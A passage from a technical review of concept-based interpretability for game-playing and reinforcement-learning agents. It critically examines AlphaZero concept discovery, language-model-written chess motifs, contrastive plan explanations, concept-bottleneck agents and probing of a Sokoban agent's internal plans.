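AlphaZero's search records a rating and a visit count for each line (a sequence of moves by both sides). Schut and colleagues compare the line AlphaZero chooses with one it rates lower. The chosen line may increase some concept, such as piece activity, or avoid something, such as losing a piece. The two lines may also be about equally good, making the choice arbitrary. The researchers exclude arbitrary choices by skipping pairs with similar ratings and visit counts.

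If the chosen line increases a concept, its vector **v** should give that line the higher score at every step. The researchers therefore solve

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · z_t⁺ ≥ **v** · z_t⁻ for t = 1, …, T

where z_t⁺ is the list of activations after t steps of the chosen line, z_t⁻ is the same for the rejected line, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, as the penalty on AlphaZero's probes did. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version has to make the chosen line win by some margin.

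Suppose a layer has two units and the margin is 1. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (1, 4) after the first step and (−1, 2) after the second. The solution is **v** = (0, 0.5), which puts the chosen line ahead by 2 after the first step and by 1 after the second. The first unit gets no weight because its activation is higher for the chosen line after the first step but higher for the rejected line after the second.

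In AlphaZero's layer 19, **v** has 16,384 entries, but a pair of lines 12 steps long supplies only 12 conditions. Some vector will almost always satisfy so few conditions, even if the network has no corresponding concept. Schut and colleagues add more rejected lines that branch off at later steps, but this still gives only dozens of conditions. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept, and the method relies heavily on how the researchers choose which vectors to keep.

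The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because AlphaZero probably learned the relevant ideas late in training. They concentrated on layers 19 and 23, where activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in layer 19). They treated the number of directions as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

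The preprint also tests the method on concepts that players already know. When the researchers strengthened a known concept's vector in the activations, the network solved more puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection sorted by theme. This is evidence that the network uses the known concepts, but not that it uses the new ones, whose vectors could still be by-products of having so few conditions.

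### Teachable and new

A concept is useful only if it applies beyond the position it came from. For each vector, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the chosen line scored higher than a rejected line at every step. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

They then needed a student that could play chess but did not know the concept, so they used the latest version from AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the finished network in less than 20 per cent of the puzzles. They trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concept vectors. The journal version links that figure to the choice of student, so some concepts may have been rejected because earlier versions already knew them, rather than because those versions could not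 learn them.

Students trained on a concept's puzzles learned to solve new puzzles for that concept faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also improved more on random positions than the students who had trained on random positions. The puzzles may therefore have improved their chess in general, as well as teaching them a particular concept.

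The second filter tests whether a concept is new to humans. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

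The formula compares the positions that arise in games, so it doesn't measure what the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which could favour AlphaZero's directions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since a new idea may be closely related to known ones and any description of it has to use existing words. They chose a formula to avoid relying on subjective judgements.

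### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. According to the preprint, they worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for learning in between. Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

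| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The percentages come from the preprint and the counts from the journal version. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, since 7 of 16 is 44 per cent. The journal version gives 7 of 15, which is 47 per cent. In both versions, the fourth player improved by one puzzle. Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

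In one of the puzzles, White wants to bring a bishop into the game, and the grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero's solution is to move it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted a move, but Black's pawn now stands one square further forward, and Black's king soon takes shelter behind it.

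A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at 6 points together. White still has the better position because the advanced pawn has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that helps prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both solutions, but solved 2 of 4 puzzles for this concept after the lesson, up from 0 of 4 before it. Schut and colleagues admit that what the two puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear, but suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces for the long term. A player could also have taken a much more general lesson from the examples, such as "consider moves that break the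 usual rules".

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Without a control group, it is hard to tell these lessons apart. Schut and colleagues compared the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the student networks, but not with the grandmasters. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess study with such controls. Some learners saw recommended moves with useful explanations of forks and pins, some saw them with placebo explanations, and some saw only the moves.

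Schut and colleagues recognise that the lesson may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They reply that top players are probably harder to influence in this way because they already look for such moves routinely. This is plausible, but even a world champion may need a few examples to learn what kind of answer a test requires, which could partly explain the first player's improvement from 0 to 5.

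The puzzles in the final test may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one test could still be easier than the other. Every player also had different concepts, so we can't tell from the other players' results whether a particular final test was easier. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and differences in difficulty as possible influences on the scores.

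The preprint counted a player's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster, but a position can have more than one good move, and the preprint records grandmasters' objections, including one about a drawn position. The preprint also counted a matching move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines, a player may also know better which reasons to give.

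The improvement is less certain than the journal version suggests. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 is too small if it describes the variation between concepts, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. A second check uses only the direction of each change. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5 per cent of the time.

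The grandmasters probably did better on the second test, but the study can't show that learning AlphaZero's concepts was the reason. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one. They tested only top players because they expected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn such ideas, and very few people qualify.

### Concepts written as rules

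Schut and colleagues' method produces examples of a concept but no description. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) starts with descriptions instead. Its system, BinProp, prompts a language model to write concepts, called motifs, as short programs that return yes or no for any chess position. One motif is "the player to move is ahead in material".

BinProp tests each motif on 200,000 positions that Stockfish has evaluated. Half are clearly better for the player to move, and half are clearly worse. It calculates

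Δ = share of better positions with the motif − share of worse positions with the motif

The motif "being ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, so its Δ is 0.56. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above 0.01, but when two motifs overlap too much, it keeps only the one with the higher Δ. The result goes back to the language model, which proposes another motif, for 100 rounds in all.

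To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, BinProp compares positions that could arise several moves after each. It selects up to three motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one, favouring those with a high Δ. A language model then helps turn these motifs into a written explanation.

Motifs can separate the two groups for irrelevant reasons. In one example, Black had a pawn on d6 after the better move but not after the worse one, although the pawn did little to explain the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore test each motif on 24 new positions. Eight come from lines that begin with the better move and keep the advantage, eight from lines that begin with the worse move, and eight from lines that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The pawn is still on d6 after such a mistake, so its presence wrongly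 indicates that the advantage remains.

The motif's score is its lowest accuracy in any group. If it is correct for 7 of 8 positions in the first group, 6 of 8 in the second and 2 of 8 in the third, its score is 25 per cent.

Press and Golubev tested eight language models on 100 chess positions. The models scored 7.9 per cent on average when asked directly for motifs and 23.5 per cent with BinProp. Every model improved, with Anthropic's Fable 5 improving most, from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent. BinProp also raised every model's score in Go.

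These scores are low. By simple arithmetic, a rule that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, since it would be right about half the time in each group and a little less often in its worst one. Real motifs can score below that because positions from related lines look alike, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about the others. The score can help to compare explanations, but 29.6 per cent doesn't mean that a typical motif explains why the move is good.

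Higher scores seem to reflect better chess knowledge. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two lines was better. The judgments from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's more often, with a correlation of 0.66. It is less clear which parts of BinProp are responsible for its results. In shorter experiments, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs without feedback. Choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the example positions worked about as well as BinProp's ranking in the four models tested.

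Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, which includes an even split. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations improved the players' chess.

### Learning an idea and stating it

In the grandmaster study, a concept passes if someone who has seen examples can then find AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test can include ideas that nobody can put into words, but it is hard to know what the learner has understood. In BinProp, a concept passes if a written rule correctly sorts new positions. The rule makes the idea explicit, but the test excludes anything that a language model can't write as a short program. The language model also gets the engine's lines in advance, so a concept that passes may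 help a player recognise a good position without helping them find the moves that lead to it.

The tests also provide different evidence about the machine. Schut and colleagues take their vectors from AlphaZero's activations, so their results are evidence about what the network encodes. BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, and Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish may choose a move for reasons unrelated to any of the three motifs in the explanation.

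Concepts that come from a network's activations don't necessarily do well on BinProp's test. Press and Golubev also tried Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, a 2025 method by Jaechang Kim and others. It uses probes for 21 concepts in another chess network to guide a language model's comments. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 5.1 per cent. But Fable 5 first had to translate the comments into programs, and a comment scored zero if no translation passed the checks, so the result may partly reflect how hard the comments were to translate.

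Press and Golubev measured how much the BinProp motifs differed between language models, but they did not test whether the motifs were new to chess players. Most of the sets include material advantage and the bishop pair, which every serious player knows. Other motifs are stranger, such as one that counts only the pieces in a block of squares around the centre and another that compares how many of each side's possible moves risk losing the piece that moves.

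Researchers could try combining the two approaches, because Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles from their study. A language model could write a rule based on some of a concept's puzzles, and researchers could check whether the rule fits the remaining puzzles but not similar positions that lack the concept. The study used only about eight puzzles per concept, so a convincing test would need more.

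## Can concepts explain why an agent chose one plan over another?

A chess player who looks at an engine's best line often wants to know what is wrong with a different move. People ask similar questions about other agents, meaning programs that choose a series of actions to reach a goal. A warehouse manager may ask why a robot took a longer route instead of going straight down the aisle. Researchers call the user's alternative the foil, and they call an answer that compares it with the agent's plan a contrastive explanation.

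To explain why an agent chose one plan over another, an answer has to identify something that makes the alternative plan (the foil) fail or cost more. A list of the concepts present in the situation isn't enough. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gives such explanations in the user's own vocabulary.

### Finding the problem with the foil

Their main example is a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go to a key, at a total cost of 20. A user suggests two foils. In one, the agent walks left into the skull instead of jumping. In the other, it attacks the skull, an action the researchers added to the game.

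The agent has a model of the game in which it can try out actions, so it can discover that walking left fails and that attacking is expensive. But the model may be a neural network or a simulator that the user can't read. The system turns the reason for a failure into concepts as follows:

1. The user lists concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "holding the key", and gives examples of situations with and without each one. The system trains a classifier for each concept.
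2. The system runs the foil in the agent's model. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent can simply switch to it.
3. If an action in the foil fails, the system lists every concept that is absent at that point. Any of them could be a missing precondition, something that must be true for the action to work.
4. It takes random steps from situations in the plan or the foil to reach other situations, and tries the same action there. If the action works when a concept is absent, the concept isn't a precondition, and the system removes it from the list.
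5. It gives the user one of the concepts that remain.

Here is how the search might go for walking left, with invented samples. The system also uses the opposite of each concept, so "no skull on the left" is a candidate.

| Situation in which walking left works | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|
| None tried yet | No skull on the left; holding the key; on the top platform |
| On the top platform, without the key | No skull on the left; on the top platform |
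| On the lowest level, far from the skull | No skull on the left |

The system then tells the user that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left.

If a foil works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that account for the cost. For each action, it calculates

minimum cost = lowest cost observed when the agent takes the action in a situation with those concepts

Suppose pushing a box always costs 10 from a pink cell, but can cost either 1 or 10 next to a wall. The concept "on a pink cell" then supports the statement that a push costs at least 10, but "next to a wall" supports only "at least 1". The system adds up the minimum costs of the foil's steps, using as few concepts as it can, until the total exceeds the cost of the plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, one fact is enough because attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

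### Noisy classifiers and missing concepts

A classifier may overlook a concept that is present, and a single mistake of this kind would remove the correct explanation from the list. This happened in the Montezuma experiments, so Sreedharan and colleagues gave each candidate a probability instead. If the action works in a situation where the concept is present, the new probability that the concept is a precondition is

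q / (q + (1 − q) × p)

where q is the probability before the test and p is the share of all situations in which the concept is present. A true precondition is present every time the action works, whereas an irrelevant concept is present only with probability p.

If q is 0.5 and a concept is present in 20 per cent of situations, one success raises the probability to 0.83. For a concept present in 99 per cent of situations, the probability barely rises above 0.50, because the concept would almost certainly have been there anyway. If the classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time and reports the first concept as absent the next time the action works, that concept's probability falls from 0.83 to about 0.06. The system removes a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01, so this one stays on the list and its probability can rise again.

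If no candidate remains, the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure. It is also too small if the full set of concepts can't account for the difference in cost between the plans. In either case, the system can ask for more concepts, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using a saliency map to show the user where to look.

This check can miss a gap in the vocabulary. An irrelevant concept that is present in 99 per cent of situations has a 37 per cent chance of appearing in every one of 100 successful samples. It would then remain a candidate, with a probability of about 0.73, and the system could offer it as the reason instead of asking for a better concept.

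### Tests on games and people

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The search found the correct explanation every time, but its confidence was only slightly above 50 per cent for three of the Montezuma foils because the missing preconditions were very common concepts. A system that required 60 per cent confidence would have withheld those three correct explanations.

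The classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate on average, and every vocabulary contained the answer. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose the concepts themselves with the failures in mind. The Sokoban test was more realistic because students unfamiliar with the research played the game and listed the concepts they thought mattered. Six students listed 25 concepts for one variant, and seven listed 38 for another.

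In a first user study, 19 of 20 students preferred a message that identified the missing concept that made an action fail over a shorter one that identified only the failed action. For explanations of cost, the number who preferred the concept explanation to a list of each step's cost is 16 of 20 in the main results but 14 in the appendix. With 14, the preference would not be statistically significant. On average, students rated the explanations they chose 3.2 to 3.5 out of 5 for completeness.

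A second study measured how long students took to finish a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. If they made an invalid move, they saw either a concept explanation, which named the missing precondition, or a saliency map, and had to start again. The 23 students with concept explanations took 44 seconds on average, and the 25 with saliency maps took 134 seconds.

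This is a large difference, but the concept explanation included the rule that students had broken, while the saliency map highlighted the switch and didn't show that it had to be on. No group played without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the saliency maps helped students a little or hindered them. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those students hadn't confirmed that they looked at the explanation.

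The students learned about the game rather than the agent. The search identifies what is wrong with the foil under the agent's model, which in these experiments was the game itself. It doesn't examine how the agent arrived at its plan. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not act according to its model, in which case the explanation could lead people to trust the agent too much.

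### Explaining one action at a time

Das and colleagues explain single actions instead of comparing plans. They require concepts to relate to the goal, which would probably exclude "skull on the left" because it only describes the situation. In Connect 4, where players drop counters into columns and try to get four in a row, their concepts include blocking an opponent's win and controlling the centre. They might explain a recommendation to play column 4 by pointing out that the move does both.

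Their system, State2Explanation, learns to match game situations with explanations. One network turns the positions before and after an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a written explanation. The two networks learn together by minimising

average of (distance between the two lists − y)²

where y is 0 if the explanation fits the action and 1 if it doesn't. At a distance of 0.3, a matching pair adds 0.09 to the total and a mismatched pair adds 0.49, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. To explain a new action, the system picks the explanation whose list is closest. It picked the wrong one about 14 per cent of the time in Connect 4, and almost never in Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft landing.

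Matching moves to concepts can also help train an agent. A Connect 4 agent normally gets a reward only when the game ends, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. Das and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward whenever the system matched its move to a concept. The agent then needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate, although a figure caption gives the reduction as about 200 training steps.

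In Lunar Lander, the agent learned about as fast as one trained with a reward function written by experts. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had taken the concepts from that function. In both games, people still had to decide how much reward to give for each concept.

In the Connect 4 user study, 75 people played three scored games, watched a trained agent play, and then played three more. People who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw only the agent's next move, that move with its estimated value, or no information. They improved about as much as people whose explanations came directly from expert rules, so the system's mistakes did little harm.

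Lunar Lander was harder to explain because the agent acts so often that the same concepts keep recurring. Among 105 people, those who saw explanations that left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions did best, and did significantly better than those who saw the full concept explanations. One grouped explanation advised the player to alternate the left and right engines for four steps to reduce tilt.

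Players' scores in both games were their average reward per action, calculated with the reward functions used to train the agents. Players therefore earned points for the things the explanations mentioned, such as controlling the centre. The results show that people learned to do those things, but not necessarily that they won more games.

State2Explanation also doesn't explain why one action is better than another. It can explain that column 4 controls the centre, but not why column 3 would be worse. And it doesn't cover actions that only help later, such as a pawn move that makes it possible to capture a rook two moves afterwards. Das and colleagues leave such actions for future work, but these delayed benefits are often the main reason for preferring one plan to another.

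### Agents with a concept layer

Neither method requires the agent to use the concepts, but an agent with a concept bottleneck does use them. As in the medical models, one part, g, estimates the concepts, and another, f, chooses the action from those estimates alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis, gives the example of two agents that collide. Their concept values may show which agent was wrong about the other's location.

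A user can also change a concept and see whether the agent would act differently. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) shows this in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door. Changing only the concept "the door is open" changed the agent's next action. This comes close to answering a contrastive question about the agent itself, since it shows what would have to be different for the agent to do something else. But it explains only a single action rather than a whole plan.

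Such agents can need labels for millions of situations they meet during training. LICORICE reduces the number of labels in three ways. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labels cover situations the agent reaches as it improves. It skips most consecutive situations because they look alike. It also trains several concept models and requests labels for the situations where their predictions differ most.

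The table compares this method with an earlier one that uses a label for every situation. It reports each reward as a share of what an agent earned when it received the true concept values.

| Task | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | Reward, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
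| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing (video game) | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong (video game) | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that using fewer labels did not reduce performance. Their benchmark also chose its actions from concepts, so the comparison can't show how well an agent without a concept layer would have performed. In Pong, at least, such an agent could not have done better, because the benchmark was the highest possible score.

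An agent can earn a high reward even when many of its concept values are wrong. In Pong, three simpler ways of choosing the 5,000 labels produced agents that got 54 to 60 per cent of the values wrong and still earned 94 to 98 per cent of the reward. Some of these errors were probably near misses, since most of the concepts had 176 or more possible values and only an exact match counted. But f may also have learned to compensate for g's errors, as in the earlier bone-spur example, so the values could give a user the wrong explanation of a good move.

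In the last column, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced human labellers. Newer systems use stronger models and ask them easier questions. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a method for robot arms, a language model proposes the concepts and an image-text model such as GPT-5.1 answers a yes-or-no question about each one. The paper argues that yes-or-no answers are more reliable than similarity scores for concepts such as the state of an object.

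Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, accept that such labels will contain errors. Their agent learns to reconstruct the concepts as an additional exercise. The concepts helped it explore, and it succeeded 80 per cent of the time in a task with a real robot arm. But because the agent doesn't have to act on the concepts, they don't necessarily explain what it does.

### Correcting and removing concepts

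To test corrections, Ye and colleagues randomly changed 20 per cent of the concept values in most of the tasks, which reduced the reward considerably. The reward recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time. This shows that f responds sensibly to correct values, but the errors were artificial. Correcting g's own mistakes could work less well if f has learned to compensate for them.

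In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the errors came from moving agents from simulation to the real world. Replacing the agents' concept values with the true ones recovered part of the lost performance.

Reading an agent's concepts can also reveal that it has learned the wrong strategy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent whose decision rules people could follow step by step. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent did no better than random play, although it could still see the ball. An ordinary network failed in the same way, but its decisions would have been much harder to trace.

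Some newer agents find their concepts without labels. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a team of agents won all its simulated battles on a StarCraft map. When the researchers fixed the value of any one of three concepts at 0, the team won at most 10 per cent of its battles, and when they fixed it at 1, it won 30 to 70 per cent. The agents evidently use these values, although each figure comes from only ten battles. The concepts' meanings are less certain. One seemed to track a particular enemy, since its value fell when the enemy moved away and dropped sharply when the enemy died, but this evidence comes from a single battle.

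*Prism* (2026) reports that adding a concept layer to a Go-playing agent did not measurably weaken its play. The agent won every game against GnuGo, a free Go program. When the researchers made it play random moves wherever one concept was active, which was in about 15 per cent of positions, it won only 51.8 per cent of games. Playing randomly that often would hurt most players, whatever the concept represented. The paper describes 51.8 per cent as close to the level of a random agent. If random play wins nearly half its games, the opponent was too weak to reveal a small loss of skill from the concept layer.

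### Recent studies with users

Explanations can help people predict what agents will do. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about when tasks would happen and which might come next in search-and-rescue missions with four agents. They got more answers right with the paper's explanations, which separated certain conditions from uncertain ones, than with a simpler kind of explanation.

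People who can better predict what an agent will do don't necessarily work better with it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found that people working with an agent did about half a standard deviation better without explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). People who heard spoken explanations improved fastest but ended at about the same level as the others. The paper suggests that explanations may interrupt users who have already worked out how the agent behaves. If so, explanations would be most useful early on, or when the agent does something unexpected.

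### When the concepts can't express the reason

All these methods assume that the available concepts can express the reason for a choice. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a suitable vocabulary always exists if the number of situations and actions is finite, because every situation could have its own concept. Such a vocabulary would mean nothing to a user. They can also combine the user's concepts, for example into "the switch is on or the box is against a wall", without asking for more examples. But this creates many more candidates, and more of them will fit the samples by chance.

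*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, from two of the researchers behind LICORICE and a third colleague, offers a way to measure what a vocabulary leaves out. Suppose that two situations have the same concept values but call for different actions. An agent that sees only the concepts can't tell them apart, and neither can an explanation that uses only those concepts. The paper defines the error of a vocabulary as

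ε = largest difference in the value of any action between two situations with the same concepts

where an action's value is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. The proposed algorithm chooses a limited number of concepts that keep such differences small. With perfect concept values, it earned more than three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, including 44 per cent more than the best of them in a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes.

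The paper also proves that using only the concepts loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in reward, where γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. This bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the weighted total can't exceed 100, but with an ε of 0.1 the bound is 2,000.

The agents needed enough concepts, and those concepts had to be accurate. When balancing a pole, an agent with two concepts scored no more than 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent with three concepts that were 95 per cent accurate scored 77, but no agent scored above 43 when the concepts were 85 per cent accurate.

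Choosing concepts well also made corrections more useful in some tasks. The researchers corrected a random half of the concepts in agents they had deliberately undertrained. Agents using the algorithm's concepts then earned 87 per cent more reward than the best alternative in a grid world, but only 0.5 per cent more in Boxing.

The algorithm can still only choose concepts from a list written by people or a language model. Some reasons also depend on what happened earlier instead of on the current situation. For these cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest training classifiers on whole sequences of actions. That would help if the user can recognise the pattern and give examples of it, but not with ideas like those Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero, for which the user has no concept.

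## Do agents plan with the concepts found inside them?

Contrastive explanations do not show how an agent arrived at its plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in an agent that plays Sokoban. They read concepts from its activations and then changed those activations.

A Sokoban player has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this study were 8 × 8 grids with four boxes and four targets.

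The agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all of them three times before each move. It learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. It has no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game for trying out moves.

Agents of this type still behave as if they plan, solving more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before moving. But many rules of thumb together might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agent's internals. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

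### Two concepts for every square

They guessed that the agent would plan one square at a time, and tested two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A square's label depends on what happens in the rest of the game, so a probe for these concepts has to predict what the agent will do.

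The probe for a square receives only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for it. If **g** is that list of numbers, the probe calculates

score for value k = **w**_k · **g**

and picks the value with the highest score. Five values with 32 weights each make 160 weights, which is too few to work out a route from scratch. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, at all three layers. Including the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network keeps most of the information about a square at that square's own position.

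Accurate probes don't prove that the agent has a plan, because an agent with fixed habits is predictable too. If it always took the shortest route, a probe might predict its path from activations that represented only the walls.

### How the plans form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several routes could grow at once.

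The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the agent evaluates its plans. In one level, the arrows first showed a route for a box through a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few updates later, they showed a longer route around the corridor. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes kept to the old route. These are selected examples, mostly from levels designed to make the plans easy to see.

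The researchers also measured the process over 1,000 games by making the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. The arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent went on to do. This shows that the agent was settling on a plan, though the plan could still have been a bad one.

Another test used levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that works backward from the far end of the corridor and so takes longer in longer corridors.

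### Changing the plan

To change a plan, Bush and colleagues added one of the probe's vectors to the activations at a square:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**_k

This raises the probe's score for value k by **w**_k · **w**_k, which is always positive. The score would therefore rise whether or not the agent uses the concept, so the test is whether the agent's behavior changes.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to reach the boxes or for it to push a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for the desired direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of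 similar length.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors, and results for the random sets varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, they averaged 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels.

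A strong disturbance on the short route may make the agent avoid it, whatever the vector represents. Consistent with this, the interventions succeeded less often when the researchers left the short route alone and added only the direction, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the box's route at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

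These results support the claim that the agent uses the concepts. If the probes had picked up a by-product of the agent's decisions, adding their vectors should have had no more effect than adding random ones. The researchers marked only the start of the long route. In the examples they show, the arrows then followed the rest of it, so the network seems to have completed the plan itself.

The same method could improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor unless it had time to wait. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. But at layer 2, the vector for the box worked no better than a random one, even though probes could read the concept there about as well as in other layers.

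### The machinery behind the plans

The steering experiments show that the agent follows a plan inserted into its activations, but not how it builds or rejects one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied this in a separately trained network of the same design. They could often read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers keeps a set of numbers for every square, one per channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the layers and classified 59 as storing parts of a path, such as "a box will move right from here".

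To test this, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased explains only part of the gap.

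Some channels store moves to be made much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second push in one of these channels until the first is over. Bush and colleagues' concepts can't represent that second push, because they record only the next push from each square.

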